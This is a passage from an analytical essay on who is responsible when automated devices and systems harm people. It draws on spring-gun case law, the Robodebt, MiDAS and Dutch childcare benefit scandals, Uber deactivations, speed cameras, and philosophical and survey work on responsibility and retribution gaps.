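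Kavka's argument permits a threat against innocent people only when the alternative is a catastrophe, so it does not cover parking offences or even burglary. Alexander permits disproportionate harm only to people who are guilty and have had notice. Neither argument justifies a device that guards against minor offences and sometimes hits the wrong person.

### Guns that fire at whoever trips them

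Landowners had long used devices that punish on their own. A spring gun is a loaded gun with a wire attached to the trigger, so that anyone who walks into the wire or opens the wrong door sets it off and is shot. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), English judges accepted something very like Alexander's notice principle when they held that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not sue after accidentally stepping on a wire. The decision caused such an outcry that Parliament reversed it seven years later and made it an offence to set a spring gun with intent to cause grievous injury, except inside a house at night.

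The best-known English case, *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), concerned an accident that predated the new law. Holbrook grew tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his home. After thieves took flowers and roots worth at least £20, he set a spring gun there, with wires about fifteen inches above the ground, and put up no notice. Bird tripped the gun, which wounded him badly above the knee. He was nineteen and had gone in after an escaped peafowl, according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*.

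Bird won. One of the judges' reasons was that Holbrook had given no notice, which suggests that a warning sign might have protected him from liability. Mr Justice Burrough gave a broader reason. Holbrook would have had no right even to detain Bird if he had been present, and "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly." A sign would make no difference under that reasoning, because a man standing in his garden may not shoot a boy for chasing a bird, even after warning him.

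The Supreme Court of Iowa relied on much the same principle in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that people had been breaking into for ten years. They boarded up the windows and put up "no trespass" signs, then tied a 20-gauge shotgun to a bed and wired it to the bedroom door. Mr Briney first aimed it at stomach height, but lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. Nobody outside could see the gun, and no sign mentioned it. Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant, came to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and he lost much of one leg below the knee, including part of the shinbone.

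Katko had already pleaded guilty to larceny and admitted that he had no right to be there. His medical bills and lost wages came to less than $3,600. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 to punish the Brineys. The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the verdict, with one judge dissenting. It did not decide whether the law allows punitive damages in such a case, because the Brineys had not raised the point at trial. The court reasoned that human life and limb matter more than property, so an owner may not use deadly force merely to stop a theft, and may not arrange for a gun to do what he couldn't lawfully do himself. It also quoted the Restatement of Torts, a leading summary of American law, which says, contrary to Alexander's view, that an owner can't acquire the right to install such a device by giving notice of it.

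Mr Briney testified that he set the gun because he was "mad and tired of being tormented" but did not intend to injure anyone. Justice Larson, who dissented, thought that the jury should have had to decide whether the couple meant to shoot an intruder or only to scare him. It is hard to see how Mr Briney could have meant only to scare an intruder, since he loaded the shotgun with live ammunition and aimed it at leg height.

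### As if present, or not at all

Unlike the defendants in *Katko*, who were sued for money, Don Ceballos of San Anselmo, California, faced a criminal charge. In May 1970 he noticed pry marks on his garage door, and the next day he mounted a loaded .22 pistol inside and wired it to the door. Two days later, while he was out, a sixteen-year-old named Stephen forced the lock with a crowbar to look for musical equipment he could sell to pay a debt, and the pistol shot him in the face. Neither Stephen nor the fifteen-year-old with him had a gun or a knife. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the judge put him on probation.

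Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar in person and so could have a pistol do it for him. Courts in several other states had accepted that reasoning, but in *People v. Ceballos* (1974) the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld his conviction for two reasons. First, he would not have been justified in shooting even in person, because a burglary of an unoccupied building threatened nobody's life. Second, the court refused to allow this defence in any criminal case, because deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firefighters and police officers as well as burglars. A person who is present, unlike a device, may realise that he has no need to shoot.

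Each reason rests on a different principle. Under Burrough's, the person who sets a device is held responsible as if he had been there. By that standard Holbrook and the Brineys did wrong, but a householder whose spring gun happened to stop a murderer on his way to the bedrooms would be excused. Under the second principle, setting the gun is wrong whoever comes through the door, because the setter could not know who it would be. The Supreme Court of California objected that under the first principle a setter's guilt would depend on luck. Two neighbours could set identical guns, and only the one whose intruder was a boy rather than a killer would be a criminal. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) avoids this by making it a crime to set a trap that can seriously injure a person, even if no one is hurt.

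Even the first principle is stricter than it sounds. A man who shoots an intruder in person may have a defence if he reasonably but wrongly believed that the intruder was about to kill him. According to a passage of the Restatement that the California judges cited, someone who sets a device has a defence only if the intruder really was dangerous. Anyone who hands the decision to a device therefore bears the risk of its mistakes, including those that would have been excusable in a person.

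If the American rules about landowners and intruders were applied by analogy to the delivery driver, the officer who launched the drone could not plead that the van looked like a courier's, because the drone acted on that resemblance alone. Those rules don't bind an army, but the reasoning behind them is not limited to land, because a person who sends a machine when she could have gone to look gives up the chance to discover her mistake.

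### Expecting the trespasser

The spring-gun cases are most useful against the excuse that the setter never chose the victim. The Brineys had never heard of Katko, but they knew somebody would probably open that door. In *United Zinc & Chemical Co. v. Britt* (1922), which the Supreme Court of Iowa quoted, the United States Supreme Court said that a setter has expected the trespasser and prepared an injury "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it." An officer who knows that her drone will meet tradesmen's vans and sometimes attack them has expected the driver in this sense.

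Holbrook is a closer match for her than the Brineys are, because he set his gun for flower thieves and it shot someone else. He still had to pay damages. His intention mattered less than the certainty that the gun would shoot anyone who touched the wire.

The owner of a spring gun, however, can state its rule in one sentence, whereas a system that has learned its rule from examples may follow one that nobody can state. Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, asks what *Katko* implies for machines that guard buildings. For example, a warehouse owner might buy a robot that has been trained on thousands of recordings of burglaries and stuns anyone it classifies as a burglar. If it stuns a firefighter who has broken down the door with an axe one night, the owner may never have thought about firefighters, but he easily could have, since emergency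 crews also break down doors at night.

A week later the robot stuns a cleaner. The engineers later find that many burglars in the recordings wore jackets with a reflective stripe, and so did she. The owner could not have expected this kind of victim, only that the robot would sometimes be wrong. The old cases don't show whether that is enough to hold him responsible, because no owner of a spring gun could claim that it was right 99 times in 100. If the robot's error rate was known and he bought it anyway, he accepted the risk to somebody, and there is a good argument that he should pay. But it would go too far to treat him as if he had shot the cleaner himself.

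It is also less clear who set the device. Mr Briney cleaned the shotgun, aimed it and helped wire the door, so the court did not have to divide the blame between him and a manufacturer. The warehouse owner switched the robot on, but its makers chose the recordings with the striped jackets. If the makers knew about the stripe and the owner didn't, the Iowa court's reasoning seems to apply more to them than to him.

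Learned rules also weaken the objection that these devices lack discretion, though perhaps not by much. The robot can be made to spare anyone in a firefighter's helmet, while a shotgun rigged to fire by itself cannot. But the robot's makers can add that exception only if they think of firefighters in advance, and a night watchman is most useful in situations nobody foresaw.

An army's position also differs from a landowner's in whom it may attack. No one may kill a person for stealing fruit jars, so the Brineys' gun was unlawful even when it hit the kind of person they were after. An army may attack enemy fighters, so "as if present" allows much more in war than on a farm, and most of the argument about an automatic weapon has to be about its mistakes.

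The judges' rules come from cases about shotguns and cover death and serious injury. Owners may still use reasonable force against trespassers. A device that only takes money does harm that someone can later repay, which is a reason to tolerate more such devices, as long as the person billed can reach someone with the power to cancel the bill.

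## Automatic penalties in government and at work

To get a wrong bill cancelled, people usually have to show that an official made a bad decision, which is difficult if no official made any decision. Australian judges faced this problem in a tax case where, unusually, the computer-generated letter was in the recipient's favour.

### A letter nobody decided to send

In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, discussed the request with both men and then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced and sent a letter in a deputy commissioner's name. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano had not read the letter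 and later could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it. Pintarich borrowed money from his bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time. The following May, the office demanded another A$344,604.90 in interest.

Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived the interest, so the office had no power to decide again, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment would settle everything. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority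 to waive so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

Justice Kerr dissented. He reasoned that Celantano was doing his ordinary job and had the authority to waive the interest, and that anyone who received the letter would have taken it for a decision. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He also found it artificial for the office to reject the part about interest while upholding the part that set a date for payment. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static," he wrote, because departments already relied on computers to decide cases in bulk.

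The majority's test might seem to protect people whom a computer penalises. If nobody reached a conclusion, there was no decision, and a demand that depends on one has no legal force. But someone who gets an official demand can't see whether anybody thought about it, and will probably pay. If she appeals, the agency may reply that there is no decision to review. Only the agency knows what its staff were thinking, so the test lets it keep the letters it likes and disown the others. (The majority did say that an agency would usually need evidence to disown a letter, and that their test might not suit every legal question.)

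### Decisions with an official's name on them

Parliaments can avoid this difficulty with a deeming provision, a law that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Under Australian social security law, the secretary who heads the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) may arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that these "are deemed to be decisions of DEWR's Secretary". A person penalised under such a law has a decision to appeal against and an official who must answer for it.

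She may still get no reasons, because the secretary has probably never heard of her. A deeming provision also doesn't make the decision lawful. If the statute says that an official *may* impose a penalty, somebody has to consider whether to impose it in this case. Putting the secretary's name on the output doesn't show that anybody did. The Ombudsman says Australian courts have not yet settled whether a person must exercise every such discretion.

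Deeming makes someone answerable for an automated decision, and Pintarich shows what can happen without it. With or without deeming, blame for a wrong penalty depends on what the people who ran the system knew and could have changed. Three government scandals produced enough evidence to establish both.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme for recovering welfare debts that became known as Robodebt. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply better evidence, the program divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned each fortnight.

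Suppose a shop assistant earned $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The program spreads her annual income of $13,000 evenly over the year, which puts $500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the program calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of those 13 fortnights and bills her $2,600, although she owes nothing.

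The program calculated correctly, but the rule that officials gave it was wrong. The benefit depended by law on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an annual average cannot prove that. Automation made this error much more damaging. Officials had long used tax records to find files worth checking, but they normally looked for payslips before they claimed a debt. Once the program was running, the agency started roughly 20,000 reviews a week, about as many as it had previously started in a year. The royal commission that investigated the scheme, in a passage the Ombudsman quotes, called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

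The shop assistant could disprove the debt by finding payslips that might be five years old, from an employer that might have closed. If she did not reply, the program used the average, and the agency could add a 10% recovery fee. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the first class-action settlement in 2021. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

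Lawyers in one of the responsible departments warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. From 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, set aside debts based on averaging. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case.

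The royal commission reported in July 2023 and criticised several former ministers. It found that one of them, Scott Morrison, had allowed the cabinet to be misled when it approved the scheme, a finding he rejects. In 2024 an inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. It could not penalise those who had left, including two former heads of department. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, but announced in February 2025 that it would.

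The government cancelled the debts and refunded what it had collected. It also distributed about $112 million in 2022 under the first settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) reports that this money was paid in place of interest and that about half of the victims would have got less than $100 each.

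When Murphy approved that settlement, he thought the evidence pointed to a blunder rather than to officials knowingly breaking the law. The royal commission's evidence cast doubt on that view, and the victims' lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024. A year later the government agreed to pay another $475 million, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The Attorney-General told Parliament that this would be the largest class-action settlement in Australian history if the Federal Court approved it (Attorney-General's Department, *Questions without notice*). About 450,000 people signed on to the case, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*. An equal split of the $475 million would give each of them about $1,060, but only eligible people who registered in time can receive a payment.

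### Michigan's fraud machine

The Australian government used Robodebt to tell people that they owed money. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide that people had committed fraud.

MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking when the benefits ended. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. Anyone who did not reply within ten days was automatically found to have committed fraud, as were some who did reply. As in Australia, the program sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly across weeks when they had not worked.

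Fraud requires an intention to deceive. Failing to answer a message does not show that intention, but the agency's rules treated it as proof. The state legislature had set the penalty, which could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment with interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds, so a claimant who missed the message might first learn of the accusation when the agency took her refund.

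The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

An earlier review of about 22,000 fully automatic findings had put the share reversed at 93%, the figure people usually quote. These percentages measure wrong accusations, not wrong payments, because some people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid. The error rate was roughly half as high when staff were involved, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. But even with staff involved, 44 of every 100 people accused were accused wrongly, so adding staff did not solve the agency's problem, and their involvement looks much like nominal review.

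In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let claimants sue agency officials for taking their property without proper notice or a hearing. It held that the right to proper notice and a hearing was clearly established, so the officials could not claim immunity at that stage. But in 2023, after both sides had gathered evidence, the same court upheld judgment for the officials.

The claimants did better against the state. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under its constitution. That October the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, having already refunded about $21 million. The individual officials did not pay. People whose wages the state had seized waited most of a decade for compensation.

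### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The algorithm often blamed for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did less than the programs in Australia and Michigan, because it scored applications but did not act on them. The Dutch tax authority paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and reclaimed the money if they turned out not to be entitled to it. From 2013, it used a program that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error. Staff then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who received a high-scoring file was not told why the program had picked it.

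Officials caused most of the harm. A parent who had missed a signature, or who could not prove that she had paid her own small share of the fees, could lose the whole year's benefit and owe tens of thousands of euros. The authority thought the statute required this all-or-nothing approach, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare, and they refused repayment plans to people they labelled as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Many of the families would have suffered the same way without the risk model, but the model sent foreign parents into this process more often.

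An in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised in 2017 that the tax authority had acted wrongly in a case involving about 300 families and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored the advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of some of the same families that year. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which divided responsibility among the authority, ministers, Parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the next month.

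Prosecutors had already declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Dutch data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality, so one public body paid another. The state promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent and has recognised more than 40,000 of them.

### "Must" becomes "may"

Australia had another such failure while the royal commission was still hearing evidence about Robodebt. Unemployed Australians on benefits must apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system introduced in 2018, people who miss these tasks collect demerits and can lose a week's payment, then two weeks', and then the benefit itself, after which they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

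Until April 2022 the law required the secretary to cancel the benefit if a person at that stage had missed another task without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that an official could spare someone who, for example, missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. The computer system stayed the same. An official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the system cancelled the payment at once. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, neither the official nor the system assessed whether cancellation was the right response.

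The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found the cancellations of income support unlawful, even though the law treated a computer's decisions as the secretary's own. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations stopped the cancellations in July 2024, after 985 of them had affected 964 people. According to the report, First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of the people using the employment service.

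No one seems to have intended any of this. DEWR's policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia, the agency that runs the payments, asked what removing "must" would change and said it was "critically important" to meet about it. DEWR replied that it expected no changes to the process, and Services Australia did not pursue the question. Quality checks then could not catch the error because the checkers also assumed that the system followed the law.

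DEWR has a weaker excuse for what happened after September 2023, when outside lawyers advising on another matter pointed out the problem. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but did not pause the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman thought that DEWR should have acted no later than when it received the draft, and that by waiting it had put the risk on job seekers instead of itself.

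By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of $872,964, an average of about $1,445, or roughly four weeks of the benefit. In a second report, the Ombudsman called the way DEWR decided on compensation unfair. People making a further claim had to find old records to prove their losses, although the government had made the mistake. The Ombudsman also criticised automatic suspensions, which can stop a person's money before anyone has heard their explanation, and recommended giving people in the penalty stage five days to respond first. Suspensions are far more common than cancellations and affect nearly 240,000 people every three months, according to *Damaging compliance system must stop immediately after damning Ombudsman report* (2025), a statement from the welfare advocacy group ACOSS.

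DEWR accepted all the recommendations of the first report in its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). In December 2025 it promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that human decision-makers would consider each person's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness and domestic violence, before reducing or cancelling a payment for missed tasks. According to DEWR, on 26 October 2026 it restarted cancellations for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks and suspensions for people who refuse work. It expects to restart the rest of the system in early 2027.

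The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objected that DEWR had not shown how its new process would prevent unlawful decisions. It said the government had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules it was bringing back. If the promised human review took half an hour per case, 80,000 cases would take 40,000 hours a year, or more than 20 people working full time. Without enough staff, DEWR's reviewers would be approving cancellations they had not had time to consider.

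### Uber's drivers

Private companies can also punish people automatically, and a driver who works through an app loses the job when the company closes the account. Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged signs of fraud. The drivers denied committing fraud and said Uber had never told them exactly what they were accused of. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, under Article 22 of the GDPR, the restriction on purely automated decisions that was later applied to the credit agency SCHUFA.

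Uber replied that people had made the decisions. A specialist team in Kraków reviewed the software's alerts, and two of its members had to agree before Uber dismissed a driver for fraud. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its reviewers did much more than perform a symbolic act. Uber had not established what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions, with a penalty for each day it failed to comply. Later that year a judge found that Uber still had not complied and set the penalty at €584,000.

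The court rightly required Uber to prove that its reviewers in Kraków exercised judgement, because a dismissed driver has no way of knowing what happened there. It also looked beyond the number of reviewers. Two people who see the same alert and have no other information are hardly better than one. A reviewer who telephones the driver may learn that the suspicious cancelled trip involved a drunk passenger, which the alert would not have shown.

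The court did not find that the drivers were innocent, and some may have cheated. Uber has good reason to remove drivers who cheat, and some reason to keep its methods secret, since a detailed explanation could help other drivers cheat. But an employer who accused a van driver of theft could not refuse to say what he had stolen, and it is hard to see why using an app should change that.

### Guilty until the records turn up

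The designers of each of these systems used a weak sign of wrongdoing as proof. A mismatch between two databases is a reasonable ground for asking questions. It can mean that someone lied, but it can also mean that she worked for only half the year, or that an employer used a different name. The accused then had to disprove the charge, often with records she no longer had, although the agency could have got the same records from an employer far more easily.

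Cost explains much of this. The agency has to pay for the time an official spends calling an employer, but not for the hours a claimant spends looking for payslips. If she gives up, the agency's figures improve, because an undisputed debt looks like a correct one. Robodebt's savings depended partly on people being unable to prove that the program was wrong.

People who do not answer may be guilty, but they may also be ill, unable to read the letter or living at another address. A quarter of the Australians whose benefits DEWR unlawfully cancelled had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or trouble reading. A default judgment against everyone who does not answer will therefore do the most harm to the people least able to reply.

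### Gaps, or responsibility that nobody enforced?

A responsibility gap exists only if nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. In Robodebt, officials met them. Those who ran the scheme had control, because they could have stopped it at any time, and several had knowledge, because they had read advice that it was unlawful. Much the same is true of the Dutch tax authority from 2017 at the latest. Matthias's concern, that a machine might learn to do something unexpected, does not apply either. Robodebt and MiDAS followed rules that people had written. The Dutch risk model did learn from examples, but the all-or-nothing rule did not come from the model.

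The best candidate for a real responsibility gap is DEWR's unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and September 2023, when apparently nobody realised that the system was breaking the law. But the people involved could have found out. Services Australia had asked the right question, and DEWR's lawyers could have asked how the computer would handle the word "may". Perhaps no individual was to blame on the strictest philosophical view, which excuses anyone who did not know that she ought to find out more, but on most other views somebody was to blame, though perhaps only slightly.

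In response to that confusion, the Ombudsman recommended, among other things, a "placemat" for staff who draft legislation, setting out who has to check that the automated systems will comply. The remedy is modest given the size of the problem, but it resembles Thompson's answer to the problem of many hands because it would give a particular team the job of checking.

Hindsight can make warnings look clearer than they were, and most complaints to large departments do not reveal an illegal scheme. That is a fair defence of officials who ignored a single angry letter, but a much weaker one if they ignored written advice from their department's own lawyers or a tribunal that kept setting the debts aside. An official who leaves such advice in draft so that she never has to act on it is more to blame than one who received no advice, because her ignorance is deliberate.

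In most of these cases, then, people were responsible but were not held to account. By the time an inquiry had read the files, many officials had resigned or retired, and their employers could no longer discipline them. Courts made the state pay, so the money came from taxpayers, including the victims. Prosecutors found no crime that fitted, or no defendant they could charge. The people harmed were mostly poor, so few could afford a lawyer to dispute a debt of a few thousand dollars until a class action brought hundreds of thousands of them together.

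An official who wrongly accuses one claimant may be corrected on appeal before she accuses many more, but a program applying the same mistaken rule can accuse 20,000 people in the week before the first appeal arrives. Whoever switches on the program therefore has a stronger duty to test the rule beforehand and to stop when the first appeals succeed, yet Michigan's agency kept going for nearly two years.

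### Why speed cameras mostly work

Speed cameras have punished people automatically for decades, and most drivers who dislike them do not claim to be innocent. A Cochrane Library review by Cecilia Wilson and colleagues (2010) examined 35 studies, and all 28 that measured crashes found fewer after cameras were installed. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11% to 44%. The studies varied in quality, and authorities tend to put cameras where crashes have recently been more frequent than usual by chance, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

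Speeding is easier to detect automatically than the fraud MiDAS looked for, because a camera measures speed directly and the law does not require proof that the driver meant to break it. The camera also records the driver's speed at the time of the offence, whereas Robodebt averaged a person's annual income and assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

The procedure for camera fines is also better. In England, the police must normally send a notice to the vehicle's registered keeper within 14 days, while people are likely to remember the journey. A driver can accept a fixed penalty, usually £100 and three points on the licence, or make the prosecution prove its case in court before paying anything. A photograph records the car, the place and the time, and technicians calibrate the equipment regularly. The fine rarely leaves a person unable to buy food, and a court can order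 a refund if the camera was wrong.

Under English law, a vehicle's keeper commits an offence by refusing to say who was driving. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this burden on the accused in *O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007). It seems fair because the keeper normally knows the answer and can give it in a minute. Reversing the burden of proof is much harder to defend when a former shop assistant has to produce payslips from five years ago.

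Speed cameras can make serious errors. In 2012 Baltimore fined a motorist $40 after a camera recorded his car travelling at 38 miles an hour while it was stopped at a red light. The city's own video proved that the car was stationary, with its brake lights on. Reporters found more mistakes, and the city switched the cameras off in 2013.

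## Paying and answering without being at fault

A motorist fined because of a faulty camera can get his $40 back without proving that anyone at city hall did wrong, because the city has money it shouldn't have. Redress is harder when a machine has killed someone even though everyone involved took care, as with the well-tested aircraft that bombed surrendering soldiers. If such cases do happen and nobody is to blame, the families may still want a culprit, an explanation or money, and they may not be able to get all three.

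### Is a missing culprit a problem?

The philosopher Peter Königs thinks that responsibility gaps need not be a problem. In a 2022 article, he accepted that they may arise and challenged the people who worry about them to say what is bad about them. He rejected the obvious answer, that nobody is under pressure to prevent harm if nobody can be blamed. Königs argued that gaps arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. A manufacturer that skips the tests is still to blame, however autonomous the machine is, so everyone who could take more care still has a reason to do so.

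Champagne answers that Königs has contradicted himself. He argues that "responsibility" names something good and "gap" means the lack of it, so a responsibility gap has to be bad, just as a calamity does. A hurricane does not have to be bad, since one far out at sea may trouble nobody. Similarly, Champagne did not mind learning that the solar system has eight planets instead of nine, but he would have minded learning that his neighbourhood had one more sociopath. He adds that if Matthias had coined the phrase "responsibility problem" instead, nobody could have accepted that it exists while denying that it is a problem.

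This settles how to use the word but not much else. Königs could stop talking about gaps and say that machines, like storms, sometimes kill people without anyone being to blame. A storm that kills forty people is a calamity because of the deaths, and nobody counts the lack of a culprit as a further loss. Champagne needs to show that the lack of a culprit matters more when a machine kills people. His best argument is that people can do without the machines. He writes that some sociopaths will be born if births are left to chance, whereas nobody has to build an autonomous robot. That is a good reason to make the builders answer for their choice, but people can answer for a choice without being guilty of anything.

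In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Da Silva (2024) mentions accountability and answerability as examples of the interests that philosophers hope to protect by filling the gaps. Neither requires a guilty person. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a gap. He thinks the problem is "responsibility abundance", where many people are responsible for the same harm. That describes Robodebt rather well, but it is less convincing for the aircraft, unless Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean something weaker than blame.

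### The wish to punish somebody

People may want a culprit whether or not philosophers think they should. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argued roughly as follows:

1. When something causes harm, people look for someone to punish, either the thing itself or whoever is in charge of it.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more of the harm that people suffer.
3. The robots will not deserve punishment, and often their makers will not either.
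4. So people will want retribution and find nobody who deserves it.

Danaher calls this a retribution gap. He offers three kinds of evidence for the first step. People tend to attribute events to an agent even when nobody caused them. Every known society punishes, and in experiments people give up their own money to punish those who break a group's rules. When choosing a punishment, people mostly consider what the offender deserves rather than what would deter others.

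Danaher's third step requires a weaker premise than Sparrow's argument did. Danaher thinks that people deserve retribution only for intended harm, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness isn't enough. An engineer who forgot one test could owe the victim damages without deserving the punishment the public wants for her. A retribution gap can therefore exist even when somebody was at fault, which makes it more likely than the gap that worried Matthias.

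Danaher accepts that insurance funds and rules that make people pay even when they aren't at fault could compensate the victims of robots, but neither gives anyone the satisfaction of seeing a wrongdoer punished. People who don't get that satisfaction may blame someone who doesn't deserve it or lose faith in the courts. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, people in Chandler, a city near Phoenix, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars owned by Waymo, a different company, and threw rocks at them.

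Kraaijeveld (2019) argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that the wish to punish cannot justify punishment when there is no clear candidate for blame. He compares this wish to an unconscious prejudice, which people may not have chosen but can still take responsibility for. That seems right as advice to a juror, but it will not much help a minister who faces an angry crowd and needs to know what the crowd is likely to do.

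### General Smith and his two pilots

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's example. They recruited 398 participants online and kept 307, after removing those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. They randomly assigned participants to read that the pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

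Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths. The researchers asked about causal and moral responsibility separately so that people would not confuse them. The table gives the differences in moral responsibility in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers spread. By convention, a difference of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

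| Difference in moral responsibility | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much less the AI pilot got than the human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much more the general got for sending the AI pilot | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whoever flew the aircraft. They held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods, but still gave it an average score above the midpoint of the scale, though in Japan alone the average was too close to the midpoint to tell. Participants mostly did not balk at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible, although Sparrow had expected people to.

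Participants also blamed the general more for sending a machine than for sending a human pilot, though less than they blamed Woods when he was the pilot. When Kneer and Christen averaged the scores of pilot and general, the two teams' results were similar. They conclude that people partly excuse the humans higher up when the pilot is an AI system. That is misleading about General Smith, whose score went up, but fair about the humans as a group. Woods had the larger share of the responsibility, and when the machine replaced him, the general took on only some of that share. The rest went to the machine, which nobody can punish.

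The experiment can't show that the general deserved any of this. Participants did not learn from the story whether he had tested EMEX2 or had any reason to expect such an attack, and his blame would depend on those facts. A survey that excused him would not prove him innocent either. The scores for the machine are also hard to interpret, because the scale had no option for people who thought the question made no sense. Kneer and Christen suggest that participants may have attributed malice or recklessness to EMEX2, or treated it as a person because that is the easiest way to think about it. The results also come from a single story tested in three rich democracies.

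But survey answers are good evidence of what the public might do, and a company or an army could exploit that response. If people will blame a machine, a manufacturer that ignored its own test results has an incentive to emphasize the machine's decisions. Kneer and Christen cite an earlier experiment in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than by delegating it to a person. So there may be two opposite mistakes to guard against: punishing a careful officer because people want someone held responsible, and letting a careless one go because they already blame the machine.

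### Signing in advance

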